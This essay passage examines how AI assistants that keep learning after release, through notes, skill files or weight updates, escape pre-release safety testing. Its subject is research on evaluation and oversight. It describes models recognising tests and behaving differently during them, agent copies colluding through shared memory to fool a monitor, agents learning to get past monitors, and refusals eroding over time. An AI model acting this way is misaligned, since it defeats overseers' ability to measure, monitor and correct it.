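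CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests by their formal wording and systematic questions, and become more careful during them. Evaluators who repeated the original tests would then see CodeBot refuse requests that it no longer refuses from ordinary users.

The Initiative limits its argument to weight changes, but text can also change how the whole assistant behaves, which is what evaluators test. A skill file on attack techniques would make the test result on exploiting flaws out of date. Saved records of accepted requests could weaken CodeBot's refusals, as they did for the coding agent whose refusals of malicious software requests fell by almost half with no change to its weights. Examples in a prompt can have similar effects, but only for one session. Only fine-tuning before release leaves the assumption intact, provided that evaluators test the finished model.

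### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually teach a model its skills first and then train it to behave safely, so no later training can undo the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the *last-mover advantage*. An agent that learns on the job is trained further after release, and this training rewards it for doing its job well. Unless the developer steps in again, the safety training no longer comes last, and the later training could undo it.

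Safeguards outside the model lose the same advantage. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers adjust their monitors to the version they release. A monitor may later flag requests that the system has learned to handle properly, and miss failures that didn't exist at release. If the agent can also see how the monitor scores its outputs, learning from those scores in effect trains it to get past the monitor.

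Some developers may want to use a second copy of the agent as the monitor, because a weaker model could miss too much. According to the essay, if the monitor can read the agent's memory and people cannot, the two copies could use the memory to cooperate in secret. But if the monitor can't read it, the monitor lacks information the agent has. Developers could stage incidents to check whether the monitor is honest, but a system with months of memories may notice that a staged incident doesn't match them.

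The last-mover advantage was never complete, because a user's prompt has always come after safety training. Developers can also regain much of it by repeating the safety training and the tests after each update, before anyone uses the new version. But Chan says in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that both the usual tests and the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour are too expensive to repeat continually. In one scenario in Chan's slides, every Fortune 500 company uses its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

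### How much scores rise with the weights fixed

Experiments with skill files show how much a system's abilities can change after testing, without any training. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 professional tasks, with and without human-prepared skill files. The files could explain how to do a kind of task but could not contain the answer to the specific task being tested. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, the skill files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The table shows five of these combinations.

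| Model | Agent software | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | OpenHands | 29.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% |

Suppose a safety rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%. MiniMax M3 would fall far below that threshold without skill files and above it with them. With the files, it also outscored GPT-5.5 working without them. Evaluators can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the gains from skill files ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Even with the same files, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 points higher in one company's agent software than in another's.

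On cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. There were only seven of these tasks, and they represented real professional work, so the result doesn't show how much skill files would help an attacker.

The gains are probably smaller in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and supplied suitable files for every task they kept. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrank as conditions became more realistic. It nearly vanished in the hardest settings, where agents had to search for files themselves and might find none that fit well. Adapting the files to the task recovered much of the lost benefit if the files were already reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, finding and adapting files raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

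Files can also make an agent perform worse. *SoK* reports that in an earlier release of *SkillsBench*, they lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. But a safety evaluator worried about misuse should care more about the best file than the average one, because someone who wants a dangerous ability can keep trying files until one works. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a single file changes an agent's behaviour, using a strong model as the judge instead of hand-written tests. A company could use something similar to screen new files.

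Agents did worse with files they had written themselves than with no files, scoring 8.1 to 11.5 points lower in three combinations. Sometimes the agent never found its own file, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent had confidently written down wrong information. But these agents wrote their files before attempting the task. An agent that practices for months and then writes down what worked might do much better.

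Evaluators already allow for some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a risk threshold, it may act as though the model has. Evaluators also test versions that they have fine-tuned, or that have not yet had safety training, to see what a determined user might achieve. These precautions deal mainly with abilities that someone brings out on purpose, so evaluators can learn little from them about how an assistant's refusals will change over six months of ordinary work.

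### Running a system through many possible histories

Testing a general-purpose assistant each time it learns something would solve the problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. They propose testing *trajectories*, the paths that a system's abilities and tendencies can take as it learns.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. Some copies of CodeBot, for example, might work for students and others for security researchers or impatient professionals. Evaluators could write the requests in advance, have simulated users respond to what CodeBot does, or let CodeBot choose its next task. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated users or CodeBot's own reflection.

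At regular intervals, the sandbox would switch off learning before testing each copy, because a system that keeps learning during a test may learn to pass tests, as both Chan and the Initiative warn. Pausing learning doesn't stop a copy from recognising a test, so evaluators would still have to make the tests look like ordinary work.

The results would show evaluators which behaviours CodeBot can develop, how often ordinary use leads to bad ones, and how easily an attacker could cause them. They would also supply training data for a *predictive monitor*, which would learn to predict a copy's measured behaviour from its earlier state and the sessions in between. After release, the monitor could warn the company that a particular copy of CodeBot was likely to stop refusing malware requests within a month. It should also give the uncertainty of each prediction, and flag copies that are becoming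 harder to predict or that someone seems to be manipulating.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early method for learning within a single session, a belief-updating formula that predicts when examples in a prompt will make a model adopt a persona. Nobody has shown that a monitor can make similar predictions for months of notes or weight updates.

Even a large sandbox leaves a good deal of room for rare failures. Suppose evaluators run *n* independent histories and none ends badly. With 95% confidence, the true rate of bad endings is below

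1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 histories, the limit is about 1%. If a million people each have their own copy, up to 10,000 copies could still go wrong. The calculation also assumes that the simulated histories resemble real ones.

### The cost of simulating months of memory

That resemblance is hard to achieve. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, developers may be able to generate a memory store as large as a real one, but not to reproduce the chains of cause and effect inside it. In real use, for example, CodeBot might save a shortcut in May because of a failure in April, which followed from a design that a user insisted on in February.

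The essay doesn't estimate how much work this testing would take, so these numbers are a rough illustration. Suppose each of the 300 copies does ten tasks a day for 180 days, and evaluators ask each copy the same 1,000 test questions every month. The copies would have to complete 540,000 tasks and answer 1.8 million questions. A frozen model would have to answer those 1,000 questions only once.

Evaluators can run the 300 histories at the same time, but the tasks within each history must run in order, because each may depend on what the copy learned from the last. If a task takes ten minutes, one six-month history takes 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. A company that releases new weights every five hours, as Cursor can, could not finish this test before each release. It would have to run the full test on its learning method occasionally and give each new version a much shorter one.

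The essay describes two less demanding options. Companies could test copies of the system at intervals while people use it, which still takes considerable resources, or test it without any long memory and hope the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that the second option would be good enough if the system learns through text and can't move far from its tested version.

Chan suggests a test that needs no answer key, which helps when the right answers change over time. The tester changes a question in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. If CodeBot refuses to write a piece of malware in one programming language, it should refuse in every other. But a version of CodeBot that had stopped refusing altogether would also pass, so the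 test can only supplement others. Researchers had not yet tried it on systems that keep learning.

### What could defeat the forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that money may not overcome. The first is chaos, in the mathematical sense that tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather forecasters know the relevant physics well but can't predict the weather months ahead, because they can't measure today's exactly. If the gap between two nearly identical copies starts at *d* and grows by a factor of *e*^λ each week, it reaches a size *D* after

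*T* = (1/λ) × ln(*D*/*d*) weeks

Suppose the gap doubles every week and evaluators can measure a copy's state to within a thousandth of the difference that matters. Their forecasts would then fail after about 10 weeks. Measuring ten times more precisely would add only about three weeks.

The second obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every series of requests tested in the sandbox could lead to a safe pattern, while an untested series leads to a dangerous one. Stored text could produce such patterns, because what an agent has saved affects what it retrieves and does next.

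A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose identical copies of CodeBot each start with one record of refusing a borderline request and one of helping. At each new borderline request, a copy picks one of its records at random, repeats that action and saves the result as a new record. Each copy's refusal rate eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. One copy in ten ends up refusing less than 10% of the time, and evaluators who ran only five copies would have a 59% chance of seeing no such copy. Real agents should vary less, because they retrieve records by similarity and also have tendencies of their own.

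Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Chaos is demonstrated if two similar copies drift far apart, but it can't be ruled out by testing more copies and finding that they stay close. Attackers increase the risk because they can search for unusual sequences that sandbox testing missed, and the behaviour they cause may last long after they leave.

Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start with today's assistants, and developers to choose ways of learning that keep a system predictable, such as update rules that make differences between copies shrink instead of grow. A developer can also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period forecasts cover, or pause and reverse its learning when the monitor's confidence drops.

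The paper argues that only experiments can show whether a general-purpose learner can avoid both obstacles, though sceptics might say that none can. Others might rely on filters that check each output, but a filter may miss a new kind of harmful behaviour or catch it too late. Some might also object that evaluators already fine-tune and attack models to see what they could become, but the paper argues that these tests don't cover what a particular copy has experienced since release. Users can already build agents that no developer has tested, which is another reason to study how agents change.

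These answers are reasonable, but they are better reasons to research the method than to use it now. Until someone builds a monitor and checks its forecasts against real deployments, companies will have to depend on simpler safeguards.

### Limits, logs, retests and snapshots

The Initiative proposes limiting how far a system may drift from its tested version, retesting it if it exceeds that limit, and logging what it learns. Companies can also retest on a schedule, or let the system learn in-house and release only tested snapshots. How well each safeguard works depends on how the system learns.

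| Safeguard | Examples in one prompt | Notes and skill files | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on drift | End the session after a set length | Compare behaviour with and without the files | Compare behaviour with that of the released version |
| Update log | Save the prompt | Save every version of each file | Save every version of the weights and the examples behind it |
| Scheduled retest | Too slow to help | Test with the current files loaded | Test the current weights, with any files loaded |
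| Tested snapshots | Not applicable | Practical for shared files, but not for each user's notes | Practical for shared weights, but costly if every user has separate ones |

A limit on drift has to measure behaviour. Counting changed words would not work for a skill file, because adding "help anyone who says they are a security professional" changes very little text but could change the model's behaviour a lot. Counting changed weights would not work either, because a small update in one direction can remove more refusals than a large update in another.

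Logs don't prevent anything by themselves, but they let a company find out when a change began and go back to an earlier version.

Retesting on a schedule can miss sudden changes. The simulated service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds behaved safely until round 60 of 100. A company that tested it every 50 rounds would not have found the problem before round 100. Companies should also retest after events such as an unusually large update or a sudden run of high ratings.

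Snapshots come closest to restoring the old assumption, because everyone uses the version that passed the tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies with a powerful internal learner would release snapshots about as often as they could test them thoroughly. However, the tests don't cover what users add to a snapshot. If a new version of CodeBot reads notes that an older version wrote, it may behave in ways that tests without those notes did not reveal. Companies could test each snapshot with a sample of users' notes, if those users agree.

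### Which kinds of learning trigger a new assessment

The leading developers wrote their rules on when to reassess a model mostly with new models and new training in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

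OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

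Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models. The company publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. The rules on timing don't mention memory or skill files.

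| What changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A user puts examples in a prompt | No specific trigger | No specific trigger |
| An assistant saves notes or skill files | Only if OpenAI finds that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds | No specific trigger before the next regular report |
| The company adds a memory feature | If the feature materially increases risk | No specific trigger before the next regular report |
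| Training changes a released model's weights | If abilities change materially; lighter tests possible for any updated model | If the model becomes significantly more capable than those already analysed |

CodeBot's lost refusals show a gap in these rules. If CodeBot became no more capable but started helping anyone who objected to a refusal, it would not meet Anthropic's condition for analyzing a public model early, so the change could wait for the next regular report. OpenAI's rule is broad enough to cover the change, but it applies only once the company notices it.

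OpenAI's rules are also changing. Its older *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) describes it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement could cover an advanced model that learns on the job through reinforcement learning, but not one that learns by saving notes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release, and an assistant that writes itself a skill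 file stays in the same stage.

Parts of the EU's AI Act and California's law have a similar problem, because they apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain more abilities from each user after release.

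The AI Act addresses learning after release for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though these duties do not apply yet. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes a system makes by learning don't count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

US law takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes, and changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to go further by monitoring devices after approval and running standard tests on them as they learn.

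Both laws allow the kinds of learning that the maker foresaw and require a new review of any other kind, whether the model stores what it learns as text or in its weights. That suits a device that reads heart scans, because its maker can define the allowed changes and test the device on a fixed set of scans after each one. The developer of a general assistant can't list everything the assistant might learn from a million users, but could still set limits in advance. For example, the assistant may learn a company's programming style but must keep refusing a standard set of harmful requests.

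Someone also has to be responsible for checking. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is least able to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Regulators could examine individual copies, which may mean looking into what each one has learned about its user. They could instead regulate how developers let their models change.
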